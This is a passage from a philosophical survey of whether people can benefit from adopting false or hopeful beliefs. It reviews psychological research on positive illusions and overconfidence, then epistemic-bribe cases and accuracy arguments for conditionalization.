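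Morton and Paul's own view requires that people can reasonably respond to the same evidence in different ways. If every body of evidence supports exactly one credence, the student has no choice between 0.45 and 0.55. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises a different difficulty, about how a person's thinking before she commits to a goal fits with her thinking afterwards. If the student were still deciding whether to begin, the same rejections might lead her to 0.45. Once she has begun, she is allowed 0.55, even though the commitment by itself needn't have improved her chances. Morton and Paul can say that both figures were reasonable all along, but they still need to explain why commitment should decide between them.

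Morton and Paul don't recommend grit to everyone. A student with savings can afford to spend two more years finding out that she was wrong. Someone who is poor or faces severe discrimination may find the same mistake much harder to recover from, and she may do better with a policy of responding quickly to bad news. They therefore warn that teaching grit in schools without regard to pupils' circumstances could do more harm than good.

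## Do people with flattering or hopeful false beliefs do better?

Economists can build models in which a little optimism makes a person better off, or in which confidence helps her start work. Researchers have used surveys and experiments to test whether this happens in practice, but most of these studies concern biases that people didn't choose. Before applying the results to someone considering changing her own beliefs, we need to know whether the people studied believed something false, whether the belief caused the benefit, and whether they adopted it on purpose.

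### Positive illusions

Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, reviewed evidence that most people think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are too optimistic about their own future. People who were moderately depressed or had low self-esteem seemed to see themselves in a more balanced way. Taylor and Brown proposed that these positive illusions help people to be happy, care about others and do productive work. This challenged the view, common among psychologists for much of the twentieth century, that seeing oneself accurately is a mark of mental health.

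Some of the evidence for illusion was direct. Researchers told participants how well they had done on a task, and the participants tended to remember doing better. But much of the evidence came from surveys in which most people rated themselves above average. If 80 out of 100 drivers say they are better than the typical driver, at least 30 of them must be wrong, but as many as 50 may be right, and the survey doesn't show which. If the drivers who rate themselves highly are also happier, that may only be because people who are good at things tend to be happy.

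A researcher can avoid this problem by comparing each person's view of herself with an outside standard, such as an intelligence test or her friends' opinion. But friends' opinions can mislead in another way. Suppose Ann and Beth both rate their own leadership at 7 out of 10. Ann's friends like her and rate her 8 for both leadership and happiness. Beth's friends are less fond of her and rate her 4 for both. If a researcher subtracts the friends' leadership ratings from the women's own, Beth scores +3 and seems to flatter herself, while Ann scores −1 and seems modest. Because Beth's friends also rated her less happy, self-flattery appears to go with unhappiness, although the two women may differ only in how much their friends like them.

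Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, found this pattern when they combined results from 299 samples with 126,916 people. They use "self-enhancement" to mean holding an unrealistically positive view of oneself. In three studies that used other people's ratings twice, as in Beth's case, self-enhancers seemed worse adjusted, with a correlation of −0.17. Other methods gave positive correlations.

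| Comparison | Strength of the link | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement and self-reported well-being | 0.18 | 237 | 117,141 |
| The same, using only self-ratings checked against an outside standard | 0.20 | 25 | 5,589 |
| Self-enhancement and well-being as other people judged it | 0.12 | 29 | 4,760 |
| Self-enhancement and later well-being, allowing for earlier well-being | 0.14 | 10 | 1,432 |
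| Self-enhancement and well-being among people facing illness, trauma or other adversity | 0.16 | 19 | 3,440 |

A correlation of 0.18 is weak. If we split people into halves by self-enhancement and again by happiness, about 56% of the stronger self-enhancers would be in the happier half. But the link was no weaker in studies that checked self-ratings against an outside standard, so it probably doesn't exist just because able people are happy and know they are able. The link was about as strong for people in adversity as for everyone else, although Taylor and Brown had thought illusions might be especially useful to people under threat.

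In a 2019 post on the blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects that someone who flatters herself about her abilities may also flatter herself about how happy she is. He also doubts many of the studies that relied on other people's judgement. In two of them, self-enhancement correlated at about 0.35 with how well adjusted people seemed to new acquaintances, but later the correlations were −0.11 and −0.22. Schimmack and Hyunji Kim collected ratings from 458 students and their parents, two for each student. They estimated how much each person inflated her description of her own personality, and found no significant link with her well-being, measured by what all three family members' ratings had in common.

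As Schimmack accepts, this doesn't prove that illusions have no benefit. Dufner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 in six studies where mental health experts judged how well people were doing. Still, if a person's own family can't see the benefit, it is probably small, or mostly in how she describes her life.

It is also hard to tell whether flattering beliefs make people happy or happiness makes people flatter themselves. In the ten studies that followed people over time, self-enhancers later did better than others who had started out equally well adjusted, which makes it less likely that happiness explains the whole link. But nobody assigned the illusions at random, so something else, such as a supportive home, could have produced both the illusions and the better adjustment.

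Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, tested whether it helps for a flattering belief about oneself to be false. In five studies with 2,823 people, they measured reasoning ability and vocabulary and asked people to rate themselves on both. For most measures of adjustment, the best predictor was how highly people rated themselves, whether or not they were right. The evidence generally counted against the idea that accurate or slightly exaggerated self-ratings are best.

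Suppose two women think they reason better than 70% of people. One is right, but the other reasons better than only 40%. If a high opinion of oneself is what helps, they will benefit equally. A third woman who underrates herself could get the same benefit by learning the truth. The second woman's error doesn't help her in itself, but she can't have such a high opinion of herself without it.

Nothing in these studies suggests that the self-enhancers had set out to think better of themselves. At most, the results indicate what a person might gain from having a high opinion of herself. They don't show whether an opinion she had acquired deliberately would work as well.

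### Hopeful feedback and lucky golf balls

William James thought that confidence could help his climber leap across the gap, and many people agree that it helps. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, found that people recommend more optimism to someone carrying out a decision than to someone still making one, because they think optimism improves performance. To test whether it does, they misled participants about how well they would probably do. In one experiment, they gave participants a short practice test, then randomly told them to expect to get either 70% or 30% of the answers right on the real one. In another, participants searched crowded pictures for the cartoon character Waldo after hearing either that they would probably do better than 75% of people or that they would probably be in the bottom 25%. Other participants, who knew how the experiments worked,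 predicted the results.

| Task | People tested | Result after hopeful feedback | Result after discouraging feedback | Predicted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages from photographs | 102 | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7% and 46.5% |
| Maths, online | 203 | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3% and 54.9% |
| Maths, in person | 109 | 54.4% | 54.0% | 75.6% and 46.7% |
| Finding Waldo in 12 pictures | 310 | 5.6 found | 5.3 found | 8.1 and 6.1 found |

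None of the differences in actual performance was statistically significant. The largest, for guessing ages, was 0.24 standard deviations, and the online maths difference was 0.06. In another maths experiment the discouraged group did better, though probably because its members happened to have higher ability.

Because the feedback was random, these experiments can test whether confidence causes success. In the online maths test, the hopeful group expected to get 68% right and got 45%, while the discouraged group expected 47% and got 44%. On average, the hopeful group overestimated its score by 23 percentage points and the discouraged group by 3. The extra confidence raised scores by about one point at best.

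Optimism did make people keep trying. The hopeful searchers spent an average of 15 minutes looking for Waldo and the discouraged ones 12.4 minutes, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. The hopeful searchers also found about 0.25 more Waldos each, on average. Persistence may help a novelist facing years of rejection much more, so these results don't refute Morton and Paul's defence of grit. But they give little sign that confidence improves what a person can do in a given amount of time.

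The participants hadn't chosen their beliefs either, but the experimenters had given them those beliefs for the sake of the effects. That makes these experiments a better guide than the surveys to what a pill might do. The main difference from a pill is that the experimenters gave participants evidence, though it was false.

An earlier golf experiment had suggested that confidence could do much more. Lysann Damisch and colleagues asked 28 students to make ten short putts each. Students who heard that their ball had "turned out to be a lucky ball" holed 65% of their putts, and the rest holed 48%, a large difference of 0.83 standard deviations. Damisch and colleagues found similar benefits from other superstitions and attributed the improvements to increased confidence.

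Calin-Jageman and Caldwell (2014), in *Replication of the Superstition and Performance Study*, repeated the golf experiment with 124 people after Damisch checked their procedure. They then tried a stronger version, with a green clover on the lucky balls, with 111 people. Across both experiments, the lucky groups did better by only 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.30. This result is consistent with a small benefit, but not with one as large as first reported.

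People who were told their ball was lucky reported feeling luckier than the others. But in the first replication, their average answer was below the midpoint of a five-point scale, so many of them may never have believed the ball was lucky. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of telling people a ball is lucky than about the effect of believing it.

More recent work is also discouraging. In *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*, Murphy and colleagues (2025) reported the first large replication project in that field, in which only 28% of the studies replicated. One study that failed to replicate had linked raised expectations to better golf putting (FORRT, *Enhanced expectancies facilitate golf putting*).

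### Daydreams and positive statements

People who can't simply choose a belief can still daydream about success or tell themselves that they will succeed. Research on these methods is more relevant to deliberate change, because anyone can try them on purpose.

Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, distinguished expecting a good outcome from enjoying the thought of it. They studied graduates looking for jobs, students with a crush on someone, undergraduates waiting for an exam and patients having a hip replaced, and measured how each group had done weeks or months later. People who had expected to succeed tended to work harder and do better, while those who had enjoyed fantasizing about success tended to do worse.

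People who expect success and then do well may have had accurate expectations rather than illusions. A student who has passed every previous exam has good reason to expect to pass the next one, and a patient who expects to recover quickly may know that she is fitter than most. Researchers did not assign these expectations, so such people might have done just as well without them.

The case against fantasies is stronger because Kappes and Oettingen (2011) induced them experimentally in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*. In four experiments, people who imagined an ideal future had less energy afterwards, on physiological and behavioural measures, than people who questioned whether it would happen or who had negative or neutral fantasies. Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2019), in *From Feeling Good to Doing Good*, conclude that positive fantasies make people feel happy and accomplished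 at the time but reduce their effort and success.

A fantasy differs from a belief, since someone can enjoy picturing a job offer without thinking it will come. Someone trying to become more confident therefore risks only picturing success without coming to expect it. Repeating encouraging sentences can also go wrong. The British Psychological Society mentions a 2009 study in which people with low self-esteem, who have the most reason to try this, felt worse after repeating positive statements about themselves.

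### Convincing other people

Confidence may also be useful because of its effect on others. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that people deceive themselves to deceive others more successfully. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this in *Deception and self-deception* (2019). They gave participants an intelligence test and told half of them that they could later earn money by persuading "employers" that they had done well. Before anyone met an employer, each participant estimated their chance of being one of the top two in a randomly chosen group.

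Schwardmann and van der Weele paid participants in a way that, like a strictly proper measure of accuracy, rewarded them for reporting what they actually believed. They asked each participant what chance of winning a prize in a lottery she would find exactly as attractive as winning the same prize if she was in the top two. If a woman privately thinks her chance of being in the top two is 60% but says 80%, she may miss out on a lottery with a 70% chance and have to rely on her test result, which she thinks gives her only a 60% chance.

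In their 2016 draft, Schwardmann and van der Weele reported that participants who expected to earn money by persuading others were 50% more overconfident than the rest, and responded less to objective feedback. The groups differed only in this expectation, so the extra confidence had no basis in how well people had done. Because the feedback was partly random, some participants became more confident by luck, and they were more persuasive when they met the employers they were trying to persuade.

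In a separate experiment, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that participants were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to persuade someone, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive. When participants could find out how they had done, they looked for information in a way that brought them more good news.

This is the best evidence that a false belief can benefit the person who holds it. The extra confidence was unjustified, and in the first experiment people who happened to be more confident were more convincing as a result. The prospect of money also changed what people privately believed, which Alston thought $500 million could not do for him. But Alston was imagining adopting a belief while knowing that he was doing it for the money. Nothing suggests that these participants decided to become more confident, and anyone who noticed that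 her estimate had risen because of the money would have had a reason to lower it again.

The advantage may also be brief. Dufner and colleagues found that strangers thought slightly better of self-enhancers (a correlation of 0.11 across 22 studies), but people who had met them before did not (−0.04 across 30 studies). Those who overrated their own competence and dominance came across as more capable and forceful (0.21) but less warm and trustworthy (−0.10), which may help them in a job interview but hurt them once they have the job.

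### Optimists after eighteen years

Overconfidence that helps someone in an interview may harm her over a lifetime. *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* (de Meza and Dawson, 2020) compared people's expectations for their finances with what happened, every year for 18 years, in a representative sample of 1,601 British people. This tests whether a belief is false better than asking people if they are above average. A single wrong forecast may be bad luck, but someone who is wrong in the same direction year after year is probably biased.

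De Meza and Dawson found that long-run well-being, measured by life satisfaction and psychological distress, was 13.5% lower for the most optimistic people than for realists, and 21.8% lower for the most pessimistic. They suggest that both groups made worse plans because their forecasts were wrong. For optimists, disappointment may also have outweighed the pleasure of looking forward to good times, and for pessimists, dread may have outweighed the relief of avoiding the worst. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* gives some support to the point about disappointment. People who turned out less satisfied with life than they had predicted reported lower well-being afterwards, but those who turned out more satisfied got no corresponding benefit.

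De Meza and Dawson couldn't assign people to be optimists, so some third factor, such as an impulsive temperament, might explain both the bad forecasts and the unhappiness. Their figures for the extremes are also weak evidence about mild optimism. Even so, their result is hard to reconcile with that of Humberg and colleagues, who found little advantage in being accurate. The difference may be due to the kind of belief studied. Few decisions depend on how good a person thinks her vocabulary is, and she may never find out that she was wrong. But what she expects to earn affects how much she saves and borrows, and within a year she knows whether she was right. Brunnermeier and Parker's model also implies that optimism does more harm when more depends on it.

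De Meza and Dawson's optimists presumably planned their spending around their hopeful forecasts. A person who deliberately became hopeful, and remembered doing so, might still budget using her old forecasts, so the survey can't show how she would fare.

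## Should an agent accept one false belief to gain many true ones?

The patient's false belief improves her chance of living, but a false belief might also benefit someone who cared only about truth. Roderick Firth, who described the original version of the patient's case, suggested a case of this kind, and *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (Berker, 2013) gives a later version. A scientist has thought hard about whether God exists and concluded that he doesn't. Her only chance of funding is a religious organization that gives grants to believers, and she lies so badly that she could get a grant only by sincerely believing. With the money she would discover many important truths and correct many errors. If she somehow came to believe in God to get the grant, would her belief be reasonable?

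### Judging beliefs by their results

Epistemic consequentialists hold that what a person ought to believe depends on which beliefs, or ways of forming them, best promote accuracy or some other epistemic good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* describes such theories in three steps. The theorist decides what is valuable for its own sake, ranks beliefs or methods by how well they lead to it, and then uses the ranking to decide which beliefs are justified. A utilitarian does the same for actions, starting from pleasure and pain. Many epistemic consequentialists start from true and false belief, a view Alvin Goldman named veritism. Those who work with credences usually start from accuracy.

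The approach is attractive because it explains why people should respect their evidence. Those who do usually have more accurate beliefs. Without an explanation like this, the rule looks like a brute fact. Berker finds the approach almost everywhere in recent epistemology, including in the work of William Alston. But if evidence matters only as a means to accuracy, it is hard to see why people should follow it when ignoring it would make their beliefs more accurate.

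### Emily and the imps

Hilary Greaves described such a case in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). Emily is walking in the Garden of Epistemic Imps and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children are in a summerhouse, and each may come out in a minute. They can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. So each has a 50% chance of coming out if she is certain that the child is there, but all ten will come out if she is certain that no child is there.

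Emily knows all this, so she can set her credence about each of the ten to match the chance. A credence that matches a chance of p has an expected squared-error penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the chance is even and zero when the outcome is certain. The penalty for her credence about the child in front of her is (1 − x)².

| Credence in the visible child | Penalty for that child | Expected penalty for the other ten | Total |
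|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 2.475 | 2.485 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) gives Emily's total expected inaccuracy as 1 + 3x − 1.5x², where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. The total is lowest when x is 0, so if accuracy is all that matters, she should deny that the child is there. Greaves calls the offer an epistemic bribe.

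With n children in the summerhouse, her total penalty is n/4 if she trusts her eyes and 1 if she denies what she sees. She therefore does best to trust her eyes when there are fewer than four children in the summerhouse, and to deny what she sees when there are more than four. With exactly four, every credence from 0 to 1 gives a total penalty of 1. This threshold depends on how the penalties are added up. If the visible child counted three times as much as each of the others, she would do better to deny what she sees only with more than twelve children in the summerhouse.

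*Accuracy and the Imps* objects that this sum leaves out most of what Emily gets wrong. If she denies that the child is there, she also wrongly denies "the child is there and the first of the others will come out", along with many similar combinations. Suppose we count equally every proposition that can be built from the eleven basic ones. If Emily takes the bribe, she is certain of the wrong answer to half of them, so her average penalty is 0.5, compared with just under 0.25 if she trusts her eyes.

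This handles Greaves's case, but not a similar one in which Emily has to distort her credence less. Suppose the ten children would certainly come out as long as her credence in the visible child was no higher than 0.5. With a credence of 0.5, her average penalty over all the propositions would be only 0.125. But she would then be undecided about whether a child in plain view was there, which seems almost as unreasonable as denying it.

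### Causing the facts and indicating them

In another of Greaves's cases, Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. With a credence of 0.5, he expects a penalty of 0.25. He can reduce it to zero by being certain that he will get across or certain that he will fall. Since he presumably wants to live, he has reason to prefer the first, but the two are equally accurate.

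Bob's case is less troubling than Emily's because he doesn't have to believe anything against his evidence. Whatever credence he adopts, his chance of success will match it. If being certain is a mistake for him, it is only because nothing he knew beforehand favoured success over failure. Emily has conclusive evidence about the child before she chooses, and she would have to disregard it to take the bribe.

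A consequentialist might hope to avoid bribes by being more careful about which results to count. Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should weigh the results of an act. In causal decision theory, she weighs each result by how likely the act is to cause it. In evidential decision theory, which is unrelated to evidentialism about reasons, she weighs each result by how likely it is given that she performs the act. The two theories usually favor the same act, but they can favor different ones when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

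Greaves's Embezzlement is such a case. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague is very good at predicting what Charlie will believe, and may have tampered with some files that Charlie has since read. The more confident the colleague expected Charlie to be of his guilt, the more likely he was to scramble the files. To scramble them, he would toss a coin for each claim and replace the claim with its opposite if the coin landed heads. If he left the files alone, everything in them is true.

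Suppose the files contain ten claims and the colleague's predictions are perfect. If Charlie is certain of his guilt, he will have scrambled the files, and each claim is as likely to be false as true. If he is certain of his innocence, the files are intact. Evidential decision theory therefore gives the same totals as in the garden, 2.5 for believing in his guilt and 1 for denying it. On this theory, Charlie should take the bribe.

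Under causal decision theory, Charlie should not accept the false belief, because what she believes now cannot change whether the files were scrambled before she read them. If she thinks it equally likely that they were scrambled or left alone, each claim has a 0.75 chance of being true, and the expected penalty for all ten claims is 1.875 whatever she thinks of her colleague. Denying his guilt would add 1 to that penalty.

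The causal version gives the more plausible answer about Charlie, but both versions imply that Emily should accept the false belief to gain the true ones. The children read her mind before they decide, so her belief both causes their behaviour and indicates it.

### The separateness of propositions

Berker thinks such cases reveal a fault in the whole approach. Critics of utilitarianism often object that it would have a doctor kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. A person may reasonably accept pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, but the five survivors' gain doesn't compensate the one who dies. The critics say utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons, and Berker argues that epistemic consequentialists similarly ignore the separateness of propositions. The truths the scientist would learn about her subject have no bearing on whether God exists,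 so they can't make it reasonable to believe that he does.

Nearly everyone accepts some trade-offs between people in ethics, but Berker thinks trade-offs between propositions are never acceptable in judging whether a particular belief is justified. A consequentialist who denies this has to call the scientist's faith reasonable.

One way to avoid that result is to ignore a belief's later effects. Under the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory, for example, scientists should choose the hypothesis that offers the best combination of likely truth and informativeness. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a scientist who follows this theory should not accept a worse hypothesis to get onto a project that would teach her more. Berker asks why a consequentialist should ignore consequences. He also describes trade-offs that don't depend on later effects.

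Suppose you are puzzling over a paradox made up of three claims that seem equally plausible, and a friend who knows the solution tells you that exactly one is false. You give up and go back to believing all three. By a simple count you have done well, since two of your beliefs are true and only one is false, but you plainly should have suspended judgement. If the consequentialist treats a false belief as three times as bad as a true one is good, a paradox with more claims will cause the same problem.

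This example works against a theory that counts beliefs, but less well against one that uses the squared-error penalty. If you are certain of all three claims, your penalty is 1, but if you have a credence of 2/3 in each, it is 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9, or about 0.67. Someone who measures accuracy this way would therefore also tell you not to be certain, and accepting the false belief no longer looks worthwhile.

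Berker's next example is a man who decides that a woman loves him by pulling petals off a daisy. Whenever he forms a belief like this, he also forms many true beliefs about it, such as that he has it and that he formed it on a sunny Saturday. He then forms as many true beliefs about each of those, and again about each of the new ones. If he forms ten each time, his one foolish belief comes with 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 true ones. Some of these are true partly because he has the foolish belief, so a consequentialist can't dismiss them as later effects. The psychology is far-fetched, and Berker has to stipulate that the man wouldn't do this if he believed the opposite, but a theory of justified belief should still give the right answer.

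### Judging methods instead of beliefs

A consequentialist could judge methods by their results, and then judge a belief by the method that produced it. Goldman's process reliabilism does roughly this, counting a belief as justified if the process that produced it yields a high enough proportion of true beliefs. On this view, the scientist's later discoveries don't help justify her faith, because the process that gave her the faith didn't directly produce them.

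Berker replies by describing a man who, whenever he considers whether a number is prime, concludes that it isn't. Only about 8% of the whole numbers up to a million are prime, so he is right about 92% of them, and he would do better still with larger numbers because primes become rarer. But his belief that 7 is not prime, formed this way, is surely unjustified, even though the same rule gives him true beliefs about most other numbers.

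A reliabilist may answer that the man's process should be described more narrowly, perhaps as concluding that small odd numbers aren't prime, which is far less reliable. But then she has to explain how to choose the right description, since any belief results from many processes at once, some reliable and some not. This is called the generality problem. Frederik Andersen and Klemens Kappel argue that Berker's example is only an instance of it. If they are right, the example doesn't give reliabilists a second problem, but they still need to solve the first. Berker thinks that one could construct a similar example for any description reliabilists chose.

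A consequentialist could also apply consequentialism only to methods of inquiry, not to single beliefs. It is sensible to choose an experiment or a way of sorting spam because it will be right most often, and to accept that it will sometimes be wrong. The man with the prime rule might use it to sort millions of large numbers quickly. But a consequentialist who does this needs another account of what the man should believe about 7.

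### The act of believing and the state of belief

Konek and Levinstein keep the idea that accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic good, but deny that Emily's belief would be reasonable. They start from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. An action is good if it changes the world to match what someone wants, whereas a belief is good if it matches the world as it is.

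On this view, people who ask whether Emily should take the bribe are confusing a question about an act with a question about a state. Making herself certain that no child is there is an act, and it is her best option if she wants only accuracy. The resulting certainty is a state, which should be judged by how well it fits the facts, including the fact that all ten children are now coming out.

Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. Her credences have a penalty of 1, while being certain that the visible child is there and that the other ten will come out would have a penalty of zero. According to Konek and Levinstein, a person is epistemically irrational if she estimates, or should estimate given her evidence, that some other set of credences is more accurate than her own. So Emily is irrational, although she couldn't gain by switching. If she became certain of the visible child, each of the others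 would have only an even chance of coming out, so also being certain that all ten would come out would raise her expected penalty to 5.

Their account also allows Bob to have any credence, because his chance of success equals whatever credence he has. Its implication for Emily resembles Parfit's view of the drugged householder, except that the benefit to Emily is itself epistemic.

Konek and Levinstein's view runs into trouble if Emily sincerely has a credence of 0 that the child she sees is there, because she then seems perfectly accurate by her own credences. They therefore need a rule that she estimate accuracy using the chances she knows, even when her credences conflict with them. They admit that this rule doesn't work in every case, because a bribe might require someone to be wrong about the chances themselves.

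The view can also leave a person with no rational option. Suppose Alice's insecure boss will certainly promote her if her credence in promotion is below 0.5, and certainly won't otherwise. If her credence is below 0.5, she should think a credence of 1 would be more accurate, and if it is 0.5 or above, she should think a credence of 0 would be. Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice will be irrational whatever she believes, and blame her unfortunate circumstances. They point out that agents can face similar dilemmas in practical decisions.

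Finally, a believer who always has the credences they endorse will sometimes be less accurate than she could have been, as Emily is by an expected 1.5. They compare her with a man who wants to give his partner a gift she desires. He could reliably match the gift to her desires by buying socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want them, but a good gift-giver finds out what his partner already wants. Likewise, they think a good believer tries to fit her beliefs to the world rather than change the world to fit her beliefs. This is plausible, but it means that they value accuracy only when a person achieves it in the right way, and a consequentialist may wonder why the way matters if accuracy is the fundamental good.

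### Whether the usual arguments aim at accuracy

Carr argues in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that philosophers who defend rules of belief by appeal to accuracy were never using consequentialist reasoning. Their usual calculation of the expected penalty for inaccuracy ignores what would happen if the person adopted the credence being scored. This is harmless for a credence in rain, because adopting it doesn't affect whether it rains.

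In Carr's main example, your credence affects the outcome. You are about to try a handstand, and a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of success will equal your credence that you will succeed. Suppose your credence is 0.5. If you became certain of success, you would succeed and your penalty would be zero. But the usual calculation gives certainty an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 for keeping your current credence. So the calculation doesn't measure how accurate you would be if you changed your credence. It scores a set of credences as a mathematical object, even in situations where nobody has them.

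A consequentialist who corrected the calculation would have to tell you to be certain of success or certain of failure. Carr finds this implausible. The teacher's information doesn't favour success over failure, so it should at least allow you to be undecided. You might even have good evidence, perhaps from a brain scan, that you are the sort of person who will be undecided. It would also be very odd if the same evidence supported complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between.

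The philosopher Michael Caie instead accepts what the corrected calculation implies. Suppose your handstand will succeed if and only if your credence in success is 0.5 or lower. You do best with a credence of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure. Since you will then succeed, your total penalty is 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. If your credence in failure were also 0.5, as the laws of probability would require, the penalty would be 0.5. Caie concludes that it can be rational to break those laws. Anyone who agrees can still hold that beliefs should aim at accuracy, but can no longer use that idea to show that rational credences must always obey the laws of probability. The same reasoning threatens the accuracy argument for conditionalization.

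Carr prefers to keep the usual calculation, probability and conditionalization, and to give up the claim that rational belief aims at accuracy. Emily can then trust her eyes even though she would be more accurate if she didn't. But the calculation needs a new justification, because if it doesn't measure how accurate a person would be, it is unclear why she should care about the result. It may even favour being certain of something while also being certain that one doesn't believe it. Konek and Levinstein offer one justification, that the calculation assesses how well a state fits the world. Carr's handstand example challenges this too, since being certain of success would fit the world perfectly once you were certain, and the fault seems to lie in how you became certain.

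### Valuing truth without maximizing it

Emily's bribe is tempting only to someone who thinks that, if true beliefs are good, people should bring about as many as possible. Clayton Littlejohn denies this. He agrees that epistemic norms depend on an epistemic good, but he thinks that good is knowledge rather than mere accuracy, and that valuing it doesn't mean trying to produce more of it. We value friendship in the same way, since a man who betrayed an old friend to gain five new ones would not be showing how much he valued friendship.

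On Littlejohn's view, nothing Emily gains could excuse her denying that there is a child in front of her. There is one, so she can't know that there isn't, and what she would know about the other ten children doesn't change that. But Littlejohn has to say what the right response to knowledge is, if it isn't to produce more of it. It can't simply be to believe what the evidence supports, because then the value of knowledge would no longer explain the rule. Littlejohn also has to allow that people are often right to promote knowledge, as when they fund a laboratory or teach a class.

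Berker suggests doing without an epistemic good altogether. An evidentialist can hold that a belief is justified when the evidence supports it, without appealing to any further good. This gives the right answer about Emily, the scientist and the number 7, but it loses what made consequentialism attractive, its explanation that following evidence matters because it leads to truth.

None of these replies shows that the scientist should refuse to make herself believe. Konek and Levinstein note that people can judge any act by its effects on accuracy, from building the Large Hadron Collider to reading a sister's diary. If a pill would give the scientist her faith, she could judge taking it in the same way, and if she cared enough about her research, taking it might be her best choice. But she would have to allow for the damage her new belief might do. Emily's error affects only whether the children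 in the garden go in or out, whereas a scientist who came to believe in God for the sake of a grant might also start to read her results differently.

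## Does an agent expect its own way of updating to be the best policy?

Before her next scan, the patient could take the drug that makes her treat an unclear result as if it were clear. If she cares only about the accuracy of her credence in her recovery, should she expect that policy, or any other, to do better than conditionalization?

### The Greaves–Wallace theorem

Suppose that 10 out of 100 patients like her will recover, and that her own credence won't affect her chances. Eight of the 10 who recover will have a clear scan, and so will 12 of the 90 who die. A patient with a clear scan therefore has an 8 in 20 chance of recovering, and a patient with an unclear one has a 2 in 80 chance.

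| Policy | Credence after a clear scan | Credence after an unclear scan | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.0675 |
| Ignore the scan | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Take the drug | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.18 |

The last column gives the squared-error penalty she expects before the scan. If she conditionalizes, she expects a penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 after a clear scan and 0.025 × 0.975, or about 0.0244, after an unclear one. A clear scan has a probability of 0.2, so her overall expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.0244 = 0.0675. The drug makes no difference after a clear scan, but it raises the expected penalty after an unclear one to 0.165. Her overall expected penalty would be lower if she ignored the scan than if she read it on the drug.

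Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that conditionalization beats its rivals whatever the numbers, given certain assumptions. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the things an agent might learn, and let p(w) be her present credence that the world is in state w. A policy U gives her the credences U(Eᵢ) if she learns Eᵢ. The penalty she expects from following U is the sum of

p(w) × the penalty for holding U(Eᵢ) in state w

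over each Eᵢ and each state w in which Eᵢ is true. Conditionalization makes this sum smaller than any other policy does.

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives a short proof that takes the possible pieces of evidence one at a time. Dividing the patient's present credences in the states where the scan is clear by her credence in a clear scan gives her credences conditional on a clear scan. Because the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, anyone with those conditional credences expects them to have a lower penalty than any others. So they are the best credences for her to plan to adopt if the scan is clear. The same reasoning applies to an unclear scan. Since conditionalization gives the lowest expected penalty for each result, it also gives the lowest total expected penalty.

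The agent's credences must obey the laws of probability. She must also be certain that exactly one of E₁ to Eₙ is true and that she will learn whichever one it is. Her policy can depend only on what she learns, since otherwise the best policy would be to believe every truth and no falsehoods, which nobody can follow. She must be able to carry out her policy. Her beliefs must also not change the facts, the way Emily's did in the Garden of Epistemic Imps.

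Under these assumptions, an agent who cares only about accuracy has no motive to replace conditionalization with another rule. Peter Brown argued in 1976 that an agent who will act on her credences should expect conditionalization to lead to the best decisions too. *Just as Planned* (Zendejas Medina 2023) describes David Lewis's argument for the same rule, which is that someone who plans to update in any other way will accept a series of bets that could lose her money and can't win her any.

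But the agent makes all these comparisons using her present credences. If she starts out convinced that tea leaves predict recovery, she will expect to do best by conditionalizing on the tea leaves. So the theorem gives her a reason to keep her rule, but it doesn't guarantee that she will end up close to the truth.

It also compares policies only before the evidence arrives. Once the patient has seen the scan, she knows that her earlier credences left something out, so why should she still be bound by them? Zendejas Medina answers with an example of an everyday plan. Suppose you decided yesterday that a raincoat would be better than an umbrella if it rained, and this morning you learn only that it is raining. Taking the umbrella because of the rain would make no sense, because you had already taken the rain into account. He admits that he has no argument that would convince someone who doubts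 that people ever have to stick to their plans.

### Learning something and knowing that one has learned it

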